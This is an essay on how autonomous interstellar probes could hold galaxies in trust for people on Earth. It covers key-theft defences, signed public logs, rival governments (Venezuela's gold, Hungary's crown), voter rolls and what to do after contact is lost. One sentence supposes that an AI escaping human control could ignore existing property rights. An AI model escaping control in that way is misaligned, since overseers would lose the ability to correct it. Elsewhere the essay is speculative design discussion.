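*A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a scheme based on repeated squaring. In a toy version, the signer starts with 7. At the start of each year she squares her number, keeps the remainder after division by 33, and erases the old number. Her secret numbers for the first three years are 16, 25 and 31, and one more squaring gives the public key, 4. To sign in year 1, she proves, without revealing her number, that it gives 4 after three squarings, and in year 3 she proves that her number gives 4 after one squaring.

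A thief who steals 31 in year 3 would have to find a square root to sign for year 2. That is easy with numbers this small, but with a 600-digit number it is as hard as factoring that number, provided the holder has also erased its factors.

A quantum computer could factor the number, so a probe would need a different version. In *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002), Malkin, Micciancio and Miner arrange ordinary keys in a tree. The root authenticates the keys below it, and the holder erases each signing key after its period. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, the Cardano blockchain already uses this method, and the signing keys could come from a hash-based scheme. A tree with 17 levels has enough keys for a million years at one key per decade.

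For a probe, this would greatly reduce the damage from a late theft. A thief who captured a quorum in year 5,000 could not invent a decision dated year 3,000. But he could sign for every year after 5,000, and a probe that had received nothing since year 3,000 would have no record of when the theft took place.

The method also depends on people erasing their keys. Avarikioti and colleagues note that a validator who cares only about profit has no reason to erase them, and that restoring an old backup brings back an erased key. *Securing Consensus from Long-Range Attacks through Collaboration* (2023) concludes that a remedy should not rely on keeping private keys safe for long periods. Home can destroy keys in public ceremonies, as the keepers of the internet's root key do, but a probe can't check that the keys were destroyed.

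### Checkpoints and public logs

A probe's most reliable checkpoint is its own record of what it has already accepted. It should refuse any history that conflicts with that record and pass the record on to every copy it builds. A new checkpoint that arrives after a long silence is less useful, because the thief may also have the key that signed it, whether that key belongs to home or to another institution.

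Buterin also suggested a softer rule, under which a computer gives a rival history less weight the later it learns of that history. With his example figures, each block of a fork that starts 500 blocks back counts for about 0.7% of its normal weight. This would let a probe recover from an early mistake, but a forger with old keys could sign enough extra blocks to offset the lower weight. Buterin generally preferred a fixed limit, which seems clearly safer for a probe.

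A probe can't store everything that happens at home, so its record has to be short. Home could keep a numbered public log of its decisions, revocations and changes of key holder. It could add entries to this log but not remove them. A hash tree reduces the whole log to one short value, called the digest. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

Suppose the log has four entries, HOLD, WAIT, SCAN and SELL. The toy hash used earlier gives them the values 6, 20, 4 and 15. Combining two values means doubling the first, adding the second and keeping the remainder after division by 33.

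1. HOLD and WAIT give 2 × 6 + 20 = 32.
2. SCAN and SELL give 2 × 4 + 15 = 23.
3. These two results give 2 × 32 + 23 = 87, which leaves 21. This is the digest of all four entries.

A probe that last heard from home when the log had two entries has stored the digest 32. Home now sends the new digest, 21, and the number 23. The probe combines 32 with 23 and gets 21, which shows that the new log begins with the same two entries as the old one. This is called a consistency proof. If the probe had instead stored the digest of the first three entries, which is 2, home would send 32, 4 and 15. The probe would combine the first two to get its old digest, then use all three to get the new one.

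If a forger changes the second entry from WAIT to OBEY, the first pair hashes to 26. To pass the check of a probe that has stored 32, he would need a collision, which is easy to find in the toy version but infeasible to find for a sound 512-bit hash. The proofs also stay short, at about 20 hashes, or 1.3 kilobytes, for a log of a million entries.

A consistency proof shows only that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries. Whoever controls the keys can still add false entries, or keep two logs and show each to a different probe.

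### A digest every year

Home could broadcast a signed digest every year, starting at launch. Suppose a usurper captures all the keys in year 5,000 and claims that home gave him the galaxy in year 3,000. The probe already has the digests for years 3,000 to 4,999, and no consistency proof can fit his decision into them. He can still add a decision dated year 5,000, but legitimate veto holders could cancel it during the waiting period.

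The digests would also help if the signature scheme later failed. An entry would remain credible if a digest covering it had arrived before the failure, much as an archive's timestamp keeps an old signature credible.

One 512-bit digest a year for a million years would take up only 64 megabytes. Sending the digests is harder. Each one, with its consistency proof and a full Lamport signature, comes to about 70 kilobytes. If home used a beam wide enough to cover all of Andromeda, the receiving mirrors were 1,000 kilometres across, and ten photons per bit were enough, the broadcast would take about 130 gigawatts on average, or roughly 4% of the world's present electricity generation. A civilisation that launches probes to other galaxies could easily supply that much power, though it would be a heavy burden for us.

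The probe has to listen all the time, including in flight. During a trip to Andromeda at 0.99c, it would receive only about 25,000 years' worth of digests, because it would be travelling almost as fast as the digests. Probes that have arrived should share what they hear, so that one broken antenna doesn't leave a gap in the record.

Home also has to be honest in its early broadcasts. Digests protect only what home logged before a faction captured the log, so a faction that took control in year 10 could write almost all of it. Home should therefore log the most important limits early, such as who may take part in a title decision and how much any one party may receive. If the probe enforced those limits, a later usurper couldn't pretend they had been different. Several rival institutions could each sign the digests during the first few centuries, when a false entry would do the most lasting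 harm.

Missing one digest does little harm, because the next one comes with a proof that links it to the last one the probe received. After a long gap in reception, two rival logs might both extend that last digest correctly. If nine key holders serve staggered 18-year terms, all nine will have left office within 18 years, and retired holders could sign a rival log without risking their positions. A probe could therefore treat gaps of a few years as harmless. After a longer gap, it should ask other probes for home's original messages and count the waiting period for any order from the first digest it receives after the gap, whatever the order's date. If it received two rival logs, it should act on neither until it had evidence to choose between them.

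A code-breaker near the probe could still send false digests before the genuine ones arrived. The probe can use its approximate distance from home to reject any digest that arrives sooner than light could have carried it. A forger who waits for the right moment would pass that test, but the genuine digest would arrive at about the same time, so the probe would at least detect that something was wrong.

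### When two galaxies receive different decisions

A faction with a quorum might gain more by sending two conflicting decisions than by sending one. Suppose two governments at home, North and South, are each due one galaxy, and North's agents control enough keys to sign a decision. They send the probes in Andromeda a decision that gives Andromeda to North and its neighbour Triangulum to South. They send the probes in Triangulum the same decision with the two galaxies swapped. Each decision looks fair and has valid signatures, but if the probes in both galaxies obey, North gets both.

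The probes could discover this by exchanging records. If each decision came with a digest for the same year and the digests differed, no consistency proof could link them. The two digests would prove that the key holders had signed conflicting records, and if the holders signed separately, the probes could identify those responsible. If one of the decisions conflicted with digests that both galaxies had already received, the probes could discard it. If a single log contained both decisions, the later one would replace the earlier. But if each decision extended the shared history correctly, the probes could not tell from the records which decision the legitimate government at home had intended, or whether it had intended either.

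Avarikioti and colleagues propose a way to stop users from accepting contradictory histories. Each computer forwards everything it receives, then waits for twice the longest possible message delay before it accepts anything. If a conflicting history arrives during this wait, which can be short on Earth, the computer accepts neither history.

Andromeda and Triangulum are about 2.5 and 2.7 million light-years from home and roughly 750,000 light-years from each other. Triangulum would receive its decision 200,000 years after Andromeda, and a copy would take another 750,000 years to reach Andromeda. Andromeda's probe would learn of the conflict about 950,000 years after its own decision arrived. If it had waited only a few centuries, it would have given the galaxy away long before then. Under the rule of twice the longest delay, it would have to wait about 5.4 million years.

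With a wait that long, anyone who briefly held a quorum could also send two contradictory decisions and leave both galaxies frozen. In the design by Avarikioti and colleagues, a freeze is permanent. Probes could limit the damage by freezing only the galaxies on which the decisions disagree, and by letting the holders of the standby keys end the freeze with a new decision that refers to both old ones.

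The contradiction could be caught much sooner at home. The probes could require every digest to have signatures from seven of nine independent witnesses, each of whom promises to sign only one digest a year. As with the one-time keys described earlier, the overlap between groups protects the probes. Any two groups of seven share at least five witnesses, so North's agents would have to corrupt five to get two different digests signed for the same year. Within hours, honest witnesses could compare what they had signed.

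Such witnesses may be the only protection for probes in the most remote galaxies. A message that goes from home to one galaxy and then to another equally far away in the opposite direction must travel three times the distance from home to either galaxy. This is impossible if the galaxies are beyond the limit of 5.8 billion light-years given earlier. Probes in two such galaxies could therefore never compare their decisions, and each would have to act on whatever it had received.

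## Who could give orders over Venezuela's gold and Hungary's crown

Even a complete and honest record from home might show a probe two governments, each claiming to be the lawful one. Custodians on Earth have had this problem even when nothing was forged and everyone agreed on who owned the property. The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank and has spent years unable to tell who runs that bank. The United States kept Hungary's coronation crown from 1945 to 1978 while it considered which Hungarians should have it.

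### Two boards and one vault

Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, which the British government considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the National Assembly declared that he had usurped the presidency and that its leader, Juan Guaidó, was interim president under the constitution. Each man appointed people to run the central bank. Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, ruled Guaidó's appointments void, and Guaidó's side replied that the court's judges were corruptly supporting Maduro.

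The Bank of England received instructions from both boards and, in May 2020, asked a court which it should follow. As the UK Supreme Court recounted in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), a judge in a related case had already written to the Foreign Secretary to ask whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state. The reply came 34 days later and repeated a February 2019 statement that Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president until credible elections could take place.

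The trial judge thought this settled the matter in Guaidó's favour. The Court of Appeal was less sure, because Britain still had an ambassador in Caracas dealing with Maduro's government and had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. It thought Britain might recognise Guaidó as entitled to be president and Maduro as president in practice, and it wanted the Foreign Office to be asked again.

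The Supreme Court disagreed in December 2021. Under the "one voice" principle, judges treat the government's statement about whom it recognises as conclusive, because the government conducts foreign relations. If the statement is clear, judges must not consider how diplomats behave. If it is unclear, they should ask the government to clarify it. If the government has recognised nobody, they must find out who actually carries out the functions of government. A probe could easily follow the first rule, which only requires reading a signed statement literally. Following the other two from another galaxy would be slow or impossible.

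The question of whether to recognise the Venezuelan rulings against Guaidó went back to the lower court. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that English judges could not recognise the rulings if they depended on Guaidó not being president. Maduro's board lost on this point too, and Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) describes the appeal decision that confirmed the loss.

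By then Guaidó was no longer interim president, because the opposition's own assembly had voted at the end of 2022 to abolish the post. Britain accepted the vote but did not go back to recognising Maduro, so it recognised neither the people who ran Venezuela nor anyone else.

### The gold in late 2026

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Padinger (2026) reports in *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* that Britain's Foreign Secretary at the time said Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government. After two earthquakes killed thousands of people on 24 June, Rodríguez asked for Venezuela's gold to pay for rebuilding. She also wrote to King Charles, who stays out of political disputes.

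In August her government and part of the opposition agreed to seek the gold together. On 21 October they announced a commission with equal numbers from each side, according to Fakti.bg's *Делси Родригес поиска връщане на златото на Венецуела*. A week later, the article found no public sign that the Bank of England had agreed to release any of the gold. Folha de Pernambuco's *Delcy Rodríguez exige que Banco da Inglaterra devolva ouro da Venezuela* reports that Britain and Venezuela had meanwhile announced that they would appoint ambassadors again. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, appointing ambassadors would not amount to recognition.

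The talks were still continuing at the end of November. Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los “próximos días”* (2026) reports that the ruling party expected a senior British official in Caracas within days, and that three delegates from each side would then travel to London. The opposition has promised checks that the money goes where the two sides agreed, according to Caraota Digital's *Confirman reuniones con autoridades de Reino Unido para desbloquear el oro*. Despite the talks, the ruling party's secretary general blames the whole opposition for the freeze, according to Últimas Noticias' *Cabello anuncia visita de vicecanciller para tratar devolución del oro retenido*.

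If both sides sign the same request, the Bank may no longer need to decide which of them is right. A probe could similarly accept any decision signed by all the rival claimants in its record. But María Corina Machado, the best-known opposition leader, takes no part in the talks. According to Seelke's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, she wants elections in 2027. A government she led might say that neither signatory had been entitled to spend the gold.

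### The crown in Fort Knox

Hungarian guards took the Holy Crown west in 1945 to keep it from the Soviet army and buried it in an oil drum in Austria. American troops recovered it, and the United States kept it at Fort Knox for much of the Cold War. American officials said they were keeping it safe for the Hungarian people and did not regard it as spoils of war.

Washington exchanged ambassadors with Budapest in 1967 but kept the crown for another decade, so recognition did not settle this case. President Jimmy Carter decided in 1977 to return it, partly because relations had improved and János Kádár's communist government had become less repressive. Carter required that the Hungarians put the crown on public display and that the handover be a gift from one people to another. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave it to the speaker of the Hungarian parliament on 6 January 1978, and Kádár stayed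 away.

Many Hungarian Americans objected that Soviet tanks had installed Kádár in 1956 and that Soviet troops were still in the country. They feared that returning the crown would make his government look lawful, because by tradition a Hungarian king was not fully king until he had worn it. Mary Rose Oakar, a congresswoman from Ohio, led the opposition in the House of Representatives. Senator Bob Dole sued, arguing that the return was a treaty and needed the Senate's consent, but the courts refused to stop it.

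Carter's supporters could reply that the crown belonged to people who lived in Hungary and had no other government to receive it. Those people couldn't vote freely on the question, and if the United States had waited until they could, it would have kept the crown until 1990. The first freely elected parliament inherited the crown undamaged, because Kádár's government had no way to use it up. A recipient can use up gold or the resources of a galaxy, so a custodian of either has more reason to wait.

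### A rule of recognition for a probe

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", which officials use to tell which laws are valid. In Britain, part of that rule is that whatever the monarch enacts in Parliament is law. The rule exists because judges and officials follow it, not because a higher law makes it valid, and it changes when their practice changes.

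The one voice principle developed during the nineteenth century. One of the earliest cases the Supreme Court mentions dates from 1804, when the city of Berne sued the Bank of England after a revolution in Switzerland. Judges then seem to have treated the government's view of a foreign regime as evidence, but by 1894 they were treating it as conclusive.

A probe's rule of recognition would be fixed at launch, or at the last amendment that reached it. Judges at home could gradually abandon the rule without anyone telling the probe, which would go on applying it. Hart noticed something similar in former colonies, where Parliament in London might still claim the power to make law but local judges no longer accepted that claim.

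The builders therefore need a rule that will still make sense long after the practice behind it has changed. The gold and crown cases suggest four possible rules.

### Obey whoever a named authority recognises

The builders could load the probe with the public key of a recogniser, a separate body whose only job is to sign statements of who speaks for home. The probe would accept a title decision only if it came with a government's signature and a recogniser's statement naming that government. It would accept the statement as written and ignore any other sign of which government the recogniser preferred.

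The statement would need a date. After the Russian Revolution, a company sued in London over goods that the Soviet authorities had seized from it in Russia. It won the first trial because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. It lost the appeal in 1921 only because the Foreign Office had since confirmed by letter that Britain now did. If recognition can apply retroactively like this, a captured recogniser could validate an order that a usurper had signed earlier, so each statement should cover only decisions signed after it. A lawful government whose decision came before the statement could sign that decision again.

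Governments that decide whom to recognise also have interests of their own. In the 1920s the British government certified that the Sultan of Kelantan, in Malaya, was an independent ruler, although he had agreed to follow a British adviser in almost all matters of administration. The judges accepted this, though one admitted that he would have had great difficulty reaching the same conclusion himself. Sega's *Венецуелско злато за милиарди лежи дълбоко в британски трезори* repeats a claim from the memoirs of John Bolton, a former American national security adviser, that the Foreign Office agreed to block transfers of Venezuela's gold at Washington's request.

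This is a serious objection, but the builders can limit the damage. They can bar the recogniser from receiving any share. Since the recogniser can't issue a title decision itself, a corrupt one would also need a government willing to act as its partner. The builders could also require several recognisers in rival countries to agree, but then they may not agree on anyone. Britain in effect recognised nobody after 2022. A probe can hold a galaxy through such a gap with little harm, but the gap was much harder on Venezuelans who had lost their homes.

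### Obey whoever controls home

Until 1980 Britain's policy was to recognise any government that had effective control over most of its country's territory and seemed likely to keep it, whether or not Britain approved of that government. The Foreign Secretary explained these tests in 1951.

English judges still ask a similar question when the British government has recognised nobody. In 1992 a judge had to decide whether a self-declared interim government of Somalia could collect money that belonged to the state. He considered whether it had come to power constitutionally, how much of the country it administered, what dealings Britain had with it and, if the case was close, what other countries thought. He refused to let it collect the money because it administered very little of the country.

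A probe in Andromeda could hardly carry out such an inquiry. Its telescopes might show how much energy people were using around the Sun, but not which government they obeyed. It would have to rely on reports written by whoever controlled home.

Conquerors can also benefit from this rule. In 1937 an English court gave effect to an Italian decree dissolving the Bank of Ethiopia, because Britain had recognised that Italy controlled the country after invading it. If the probes followed the same rule, someone who conquered the solar system might gain ten billion galaxies.

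Defenders of obeying whoever is in charge today could say that a conqueror who holds home long enough will get the keys, the archives and the power of appointment anyway, and that most governments have some violence in their past. Kádár had ruled for 21 years when Carter decided to return the crown. These points are true, but they support a long qualifying period, perhaps a thousand years, before the probe obeys a government. The rule might be tolerable as a last resort, if every recogniser had been silent for ten thousand years and one government had signed home's yearly digests throughout. Even then, obeying that government would be better than leaving the galaxy idle only if it were decent, and the probe would have no good way to judge that.

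### Obey the result of a procedure that leaves a record

In medieval Hungary, a king's coronation counted only if the archbishop of Esztergom performed it in Székesfehérvár with the Holy Crown. Charles I had two coronations that didn't meet all three conditions before a third, in 1310, did.

A probe could check a vote in much the same spirit. Suppose ten billion registered voters each sign a ballot using the largest version of ML-DSA. The signatures alone come to about 46 terabytes, which would take some 660 million years to send at the rate assumed earlier for the yearly digests. Home could instead arrange the ballots in a hash tree and send its digest with a sample of 20,000 ballots, which the digest itself determines. If 1% of all the ballots were fakes, the chance that the sample contained none would be

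0.99²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10⁸⁷

The chance needs to be tiny because a forger can rearrange his fakes and try again until he gets a clean sample. With the voters' keys and the proofs that link them to the register, the sample is about 230 megabytes. That would still take 3,300 years to send at the same rate, so people at home would want a more powerful transmitter for elections.

Such a check can show that registered keys signed the ballots, but not that the voters were free or that they were all real people.

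People can also follow a procedure exactly and get a result that most of the country rejects. In 1440 a lady-in-waiting stole the Holy Crown for Hungary's widowed queen, and the archbishop used it to crown the queen's twelve-week-old son in the required town. The nobles had already chosen the king of Poland. They declared that the crown's force came from the consent of the kingdom, and had the archbishop crown the Polish king with a different crown. A probe that checked for the right archbishop, town and crown would have obeyed the baby's guardians. In Venezuela, Guaidó and Maduro both claimed to be following the same constitution, with Guaidó relying on one of its articles and Maduro on the country's highest constitutional court.

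The Hungarian nobles could set the procedure aside because they were there. A probe can't do that, so its builders should write a procedure that needs as little interpretation as possible. "Two-thirds of the registered keys signed" is much safer than "the presidency fell vacant". If two results still passed every test, the recognisers could choose between them. The procedure seems the best of the four rules to put first, since it mostly requires the probe to count and compare, which it can do well.

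### Let each owner sign for their own part

If each owner can give orders over one share, nobody has to speak for all of them. The builders would load a key for every owner, and the probe would let each key direct only its owner's share. The hashes of ten billion people's keys would take up 640 gigabytes. A thief who stole one key would get one share, whereas under central control the thief would get everything. Venezuela's gold could in principle be divided the same way, with roughly a gram for each of about thirty million people.

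A list of owners made at launch settles ownership at launch, which custody was supposed to avoid. The list would also become less useful as keys went missing. If 1% of the remaining keys were lost every year, half would be gone in about 69 years.

People at home could fix the second problem by letting owners name successors and returning a share to a common pool after a thousand years of silence. The first problem is harder to fix, and it is probably best to use this rule only for the last step. People would decide on the list later, by the procedure above, and each person on it would then direct their own share. A faction that seized the government after the list had gone out could not then redirect everyone's galaxies with one message. It would have to obtain the keys one by one, though a government that could search every house might manage that.

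### When home is no longer the same home

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks when a city remains the same city. The question mattered in practice because when a tyranny or an oligarchy fell, some people refused to pay its debts, on the grounds that the tyrant had borrowed the money, not the city.

Aristotle thinks a city is the same mainly when its constitution is the same, just as the same singers make a different chorus when they perform a tragedy instead of a comedy. Walls don't make a city, since someone could build a wall round the whole Peloponnese, and it isn't enough for the same stock of people to go on living there. He leaves open whether, after the constitution changes, the new city should pay the old one's debts.

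Modern law mostly disagrees with Aristotle and holds that a state survives its revolutions. The UK Supreme Court never doubted that Venezuela was still the same state. Hungary was a kingdom when the guards buried the crown, but it became a republic in 1946 and a people's republic in 1949, so by Aristotle's test Carter gave the crown to a different state from the one that had lost it.

Neither view suits a probe very well. If home means a constitution, even a justified revolution leaves nobody entitled to give orders. If home means a territory and its population, a conqueror gains the right to give them. The population may also leave. If 99% of humanity lived around other stars by the year 10,000, a rule naming the government of Earth would put the remaining 1% in charge.

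Any test that compared home with a description written at launch would eventually fail. If people kept 99% of their constitution each century, about 37% of the original would be left after ten thousand years and 0.004% after a hundred thousand. The probe could instead check that people had adopted each version under the rules of the previous one, with every step in the public log. But lawful steps can lead to a dictatorship. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler the power to legislate by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted no. A probe that checked only the record of the vote would have accepted the change. The builders may therefore want to make the limit on any one party's share impossible to amend.

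### Who belongs in the electorate

People can't choose the first list of voters by voting, because that vote would need a list too. The political philosopher Robert Goodin took up this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Including everyone the decision affects seems natural but is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote. On Earth that would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

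Letting everyone alive vote is impractical for most government, but it suits a decision about title rather well, because anyone might receive a galaxy or be denied one and so has a claim to vote. It would also settle arguments about whether emigrants count. Some 3.6 million people had left Venezuela by February 2019, and a rule that counted only residents would have let the government improve its chances by driving its opponents out.

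Deciding by headcount becomes dangerous if people can copy themselves, for example as minds running on computers. One person whose copies doubled every hour would outnumber ten billion others in 34 hours. Slower growth has the same effect over longer periods. A group that grew 0.1% a year faster than everyone else would grow about 22,000-fold relative to them over ten thousand years.

Home could give votes and shares to each family line instead of each person, so that nobody could gain by copying themselves. If Ana made 99 copies of herself and Ben made none, the hundred Anas would have one vote and one share between them, and Ben would also have one of each. Many legal systems already treat inheritance this way, letting a dead heir's children divide that heir's portion.

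The objection is that the ninety-ninth Ana did not choose to belong to a large family. After a few centuries she may have little in common with the others, yet she gets a hundredth of what Ben does. A compromise would guarantee every person a modest minimum and divide the rest by line, though this would still give people some reason to create more people. The builders could reduce that incentive by fixing a cut-off date before they announced the vote. These rules only work if somebody at home can tell a new person from a program that merely holds a key, and a probe would have to trust their judgment.

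### Owners who do not exist yet

Someone born in the year 5000 can't hold a key at launch or vote before their birth. English law addresses the same problem on a small scale in family trusts. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a judge can consent to a change on behalf of unborn beneficiaries if the change benefits them. Home could appoint guardians with a similar power to block a title decision that left future people with nothing. The guardians would have to guess what those people would want, and people not yet born couldn't remove them for guessing badly.

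It would be simpler to hold back a share, as *AI 2040*'s instalments would. This need not be a great sacrifice. If ten billion people were born every century for a million years, dividing ten billion galaxies equally among all 100 trillion of them would still give each person about ten million stars. This assumes the population stays near its present size, but it might grow if people had galaxies to fill.

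The people who eventually receive the reserve might dislike its terms. Since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who together own everything in an English trust have been able to end it, whatever the founder wanted, unless someone unborn might still have a claim. If a probe's beneficiaries included all future people, applying that exception strictly would bind everyone to the founders' wishes for as long as the reserve lasted. English law prevents this by limiting most private trusts to 125 years, though a message to Andromeda would cover only 0.005% of the distance in that time.

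The builders could allow descendants to change the terms slowly. They might require large majorities in three votes held at least a century apart, so that most voters in the last had not voted in the first. If people lived for thousands of years, the gaps would have to be longer, or the rule could require a majority among voters born since the previous vote. The founders' limit on any one party's share should be harder to change than the other terms, because it protects people who are not there to vote.

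### If present claims do not survive

All these arrangements assume that somebody at home will still recognize the claims of today's people or their heirs. Some writers on advanced AI doubt that existing property rights will last that long. An AI that escaped human control might ignore them, and a small group controlling a powerful AI could write new ones. Others expect property to survive, because companies would probably train their systems to obey existing law and the people best placed to change that law would mostly be rich already.

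Hungary's experience supports the doubters, because most large property claims there were extinguished in less than fifty years without any new technology. In the spring of 1945, as the guards were taking the crown west, a new government began to break up the great estates, and the communists later nationalised most of the economy. After 1990 the state partly compensated former owners with vouchers.

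A probe launched with a list of owners would keep enforcing that list after everyone at home had stopped recognizing it. This is a good reason to load few or no names before launch. A procedure for making the list would still be usable under a new property law, as long as someone at home knew how to carry it out.

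## Britain's letters of last resort and decisions made without contact

A procedure for choosing owners is useless if everyone who could carry it out is dead, or if the probe can no longer receive their messages. Britain has planned for a similar loss of contact since its navy began nuclear missile patrols in the late 1960s. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each of the country's missile submarines. A commander may open his letter, which tells him what to do, only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe inside another safe until a new prime minister's letters replace them, and then officials destroy them unopened. Andy Burnham became the latest prime minister to have this task in July 2026. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) notes that no commander has ever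 opened a letter.

### What is documented and what is only reported

The government kept the whole arrangement secret until 2008, when it released some of the procedures for a BBC radio programme. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, keeps to this public material, although he used to be the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command. He confirms that only the prime minister knows what the letter says and that a commander must complete a long process before opening it, but he doesn't list the process's many stages.

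The fullest official account concerns Polaris, the missile that preceded Trident. It is a declassified government brief from the 1980s, quoted in Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on a defence blog. Under the brief, the commander was to open an envelope from the head of the fleet if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope set out when he could open a second one, from the prime minister, so four hours of silence alone did not entitle him to open the second.

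Accounts of the current checks come from journalists and historians. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes a series of checks, including listening for radio transmissions. The historian Peter Hennessy has written that the ultimate test is failing to pick up the BBC's *Today* programme for a few days.

The options the letters may give are also known only by hearsay. The London Economic reports Hennessy's list of four: retaliate, don't retaliate, join the forces of an ally (usually America or Australia), or use your own judgement. Il Post gives much the same list, with Canada instead of Australia, and adds that officers bring the prime minister some draft letters and a shredder. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the defence ministry, when asked for documents on the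 options, said it had none. The ministry also said that nobody appears to keep old letters, so historians may never be able to check the list.

### How much silence proves

Silence can mean that the transmitter has failed. STV News' *John Major told UK's nuclear communications vulnerable* reports that a secret briefing for Major, who became prime minister in 1990, called the system for reaching the Polaris submarines "inadequate and vulnerable". Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reports that a relay system for Trident failed in mid-air and that the defence ministry would not say whether weather or sabotage was the cause.

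People who are cut off can also misread the little they hear. Cutler (2026), in *One Dark Night in the Sargasso Sea*, recounts how American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The submarine's captain, who had a nuclear torpedo on board, became convinced that fighting had begun.

A British submarine commander avoids transmitting because it could reveal his position, so he can't easily ask whether the government still exists. A probe in Andromeda could send a query, but it would not receive a reply for five million years.

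However, a probe can wait for millions of years. According to the 1980s brief, the head of the air force's Strike Command could order nuclear retaliation on his own authority in an emergency because bombers had to take off to survive an attack and would soon run out of fuel. The head of the fleet could not, because submarines could stay hidden until somebody with authority contacted them. On this reasoning, a custodian that can safely wait, such as a probe, needs less freedom to act alone.

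How long the probe should wait depends on what usually interrupts the broadcasts. Suppose that each year home has a one-in-a-million chance of ending for good and a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling silent temporarily. If temporary silences last 100 years on average and have the same chance of ending every year, a probe that has heard nothing for 500 years should put the chance that home has gone at about 14%. After 1,000 years, the chance is about 96%.

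But some interruptions might be dark ages that last far longer than average. If the chance that an interruption outlasts T years is 100/T, the chance that home is gone is only about 1% after a thousand years of silence and about 66% after 100,000 years. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions, so a cautious designer would set the limit at hundreds of thousands of years or more.

The designers would have to choose a date for the probe to stop waiting, because the expansion of space doesn't set a natural limit either. Messages sent closer to a remote galaxy's deadline take ever longer to arrive, so the probe can never be sure it has received the last one. Under the exponential formula, a probe in a galaxy now 10 billion light-years away could wait until 100 billion years from now. By then it could have received everything home sent except during the final 96 million years before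 the deadline, about 1% of the total sending time.

### What a probe could do after a long silence

The simplest default is for a probe to keep holding its galaxy, much as a letter of last resort might order a submarine commander not to retaliate. Waiting loses little for a very long time and leaves every other choice open. But if home is gone for good, the galaxy stays idle forever, and so may every other galaxy held under the same rule.

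The builders could instead load a division of shares into the probe at launch and tell it to apply that division if it stops hearing from home. This would ensure that somebody eventually benefited, but it would also bring back the dispute over shares at launch that custody was meant to avoid.

Passing title to local inhabitants would favour the people best placed to use the galaxy, whether they were settlers who arrived after the probe or a species that evolved there. English law similarly lets squatters apply to own registered land after occupying it for ten years, but the registrar must first notify the owner, who can object and usually then has two years to evict them. If a probe notified its owner and heard nothing, the owner might be dead, or the reply might not have had time to arrive. And if living in a galaxy could earn title to it, settlers would have a reason to race there.

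Forethought suggests that its guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact. A custodian that did this would in effect leave the galaxy to whoever was already there, or to whoever arrived first.

Finally, the probe could work out what the owners would have decided. This seems most reasonable if the probe lost contact with home near the end of a long public debate it had been following. After a million years without news, it would be guessing what people might have come to want in circumstances it knew nothing about. Forethought presents its guard as an alternative to having an immensely wise AI make all the important decisions in each star system. It thinks that relying on such an AI could mean giving up freedom altogether. A probe that chose the owners itself would come close to being such an AI.

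### Who gains from silence

A default can also give a party a reason to silence home. If a party expects a share s from the genuine title decision and would receive a share b under the default, it gains b − s when the decision never arrives. If the decision and the default each allocate everything, the shares in each add up to one, so the parties' gains and losses from silence add up to zero. Therefore, unless the two divisions are identical, at least one party would be better off if the decision never arrived.

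Suppose a default division, fixed at launch, applies if the probes stop hearing from home. North would get 60% of ten billion galaxies under the default but expects only 40% from a coming vote. Silencing home, by jamming the receivers or destroying the transmitter, would gain North two billion galaxies, so even a plan with a 1% chance of success would be worth 20 million on average. If the default also applied whenever home missed a deadline for deciding, North could trigger it by stalling the talks. The default should therefore apply only when home is silent, so that home's yearly bulletins keep it from taking effect while talks continue.

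The builders could weaken the temptation to silence home by releasing only a fraction f of the galaxy's resources under the default. North would gain from silencing home only if f × 60% exceeded 40%, so releasing half would remove its motive. But a party that stood to get 20% under the default and 5% from the vote would still gain unless f were a quarter or less. If the probes kept holding everything, f would be zero and nobody would get a share by silencing home. Someone might still do it out of spite, or threaten to do it as blackmail.

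Passing title to local inhabitants when contact is lost creates the worst incentive, because the people who would gain live next to the receiver and can most easily jam it. An impartial estimate of what home would have decided is better, since it should give each party about what it expected anyway. But a party that had just learned it was losing the vote could destroy the transmitter before the result went out, and the probe would then award it a share based on earlier opinion polls.

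Britain relies on secrecy to avoid rewarding an attacker. Gower points out that an enemy can't rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has written. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* says officials maintain "deliberate ambiguity" about when Britain would use its weapons. A probe couldn't keep sealed default instructions secret for long, because anyone who captured one copy could read them.

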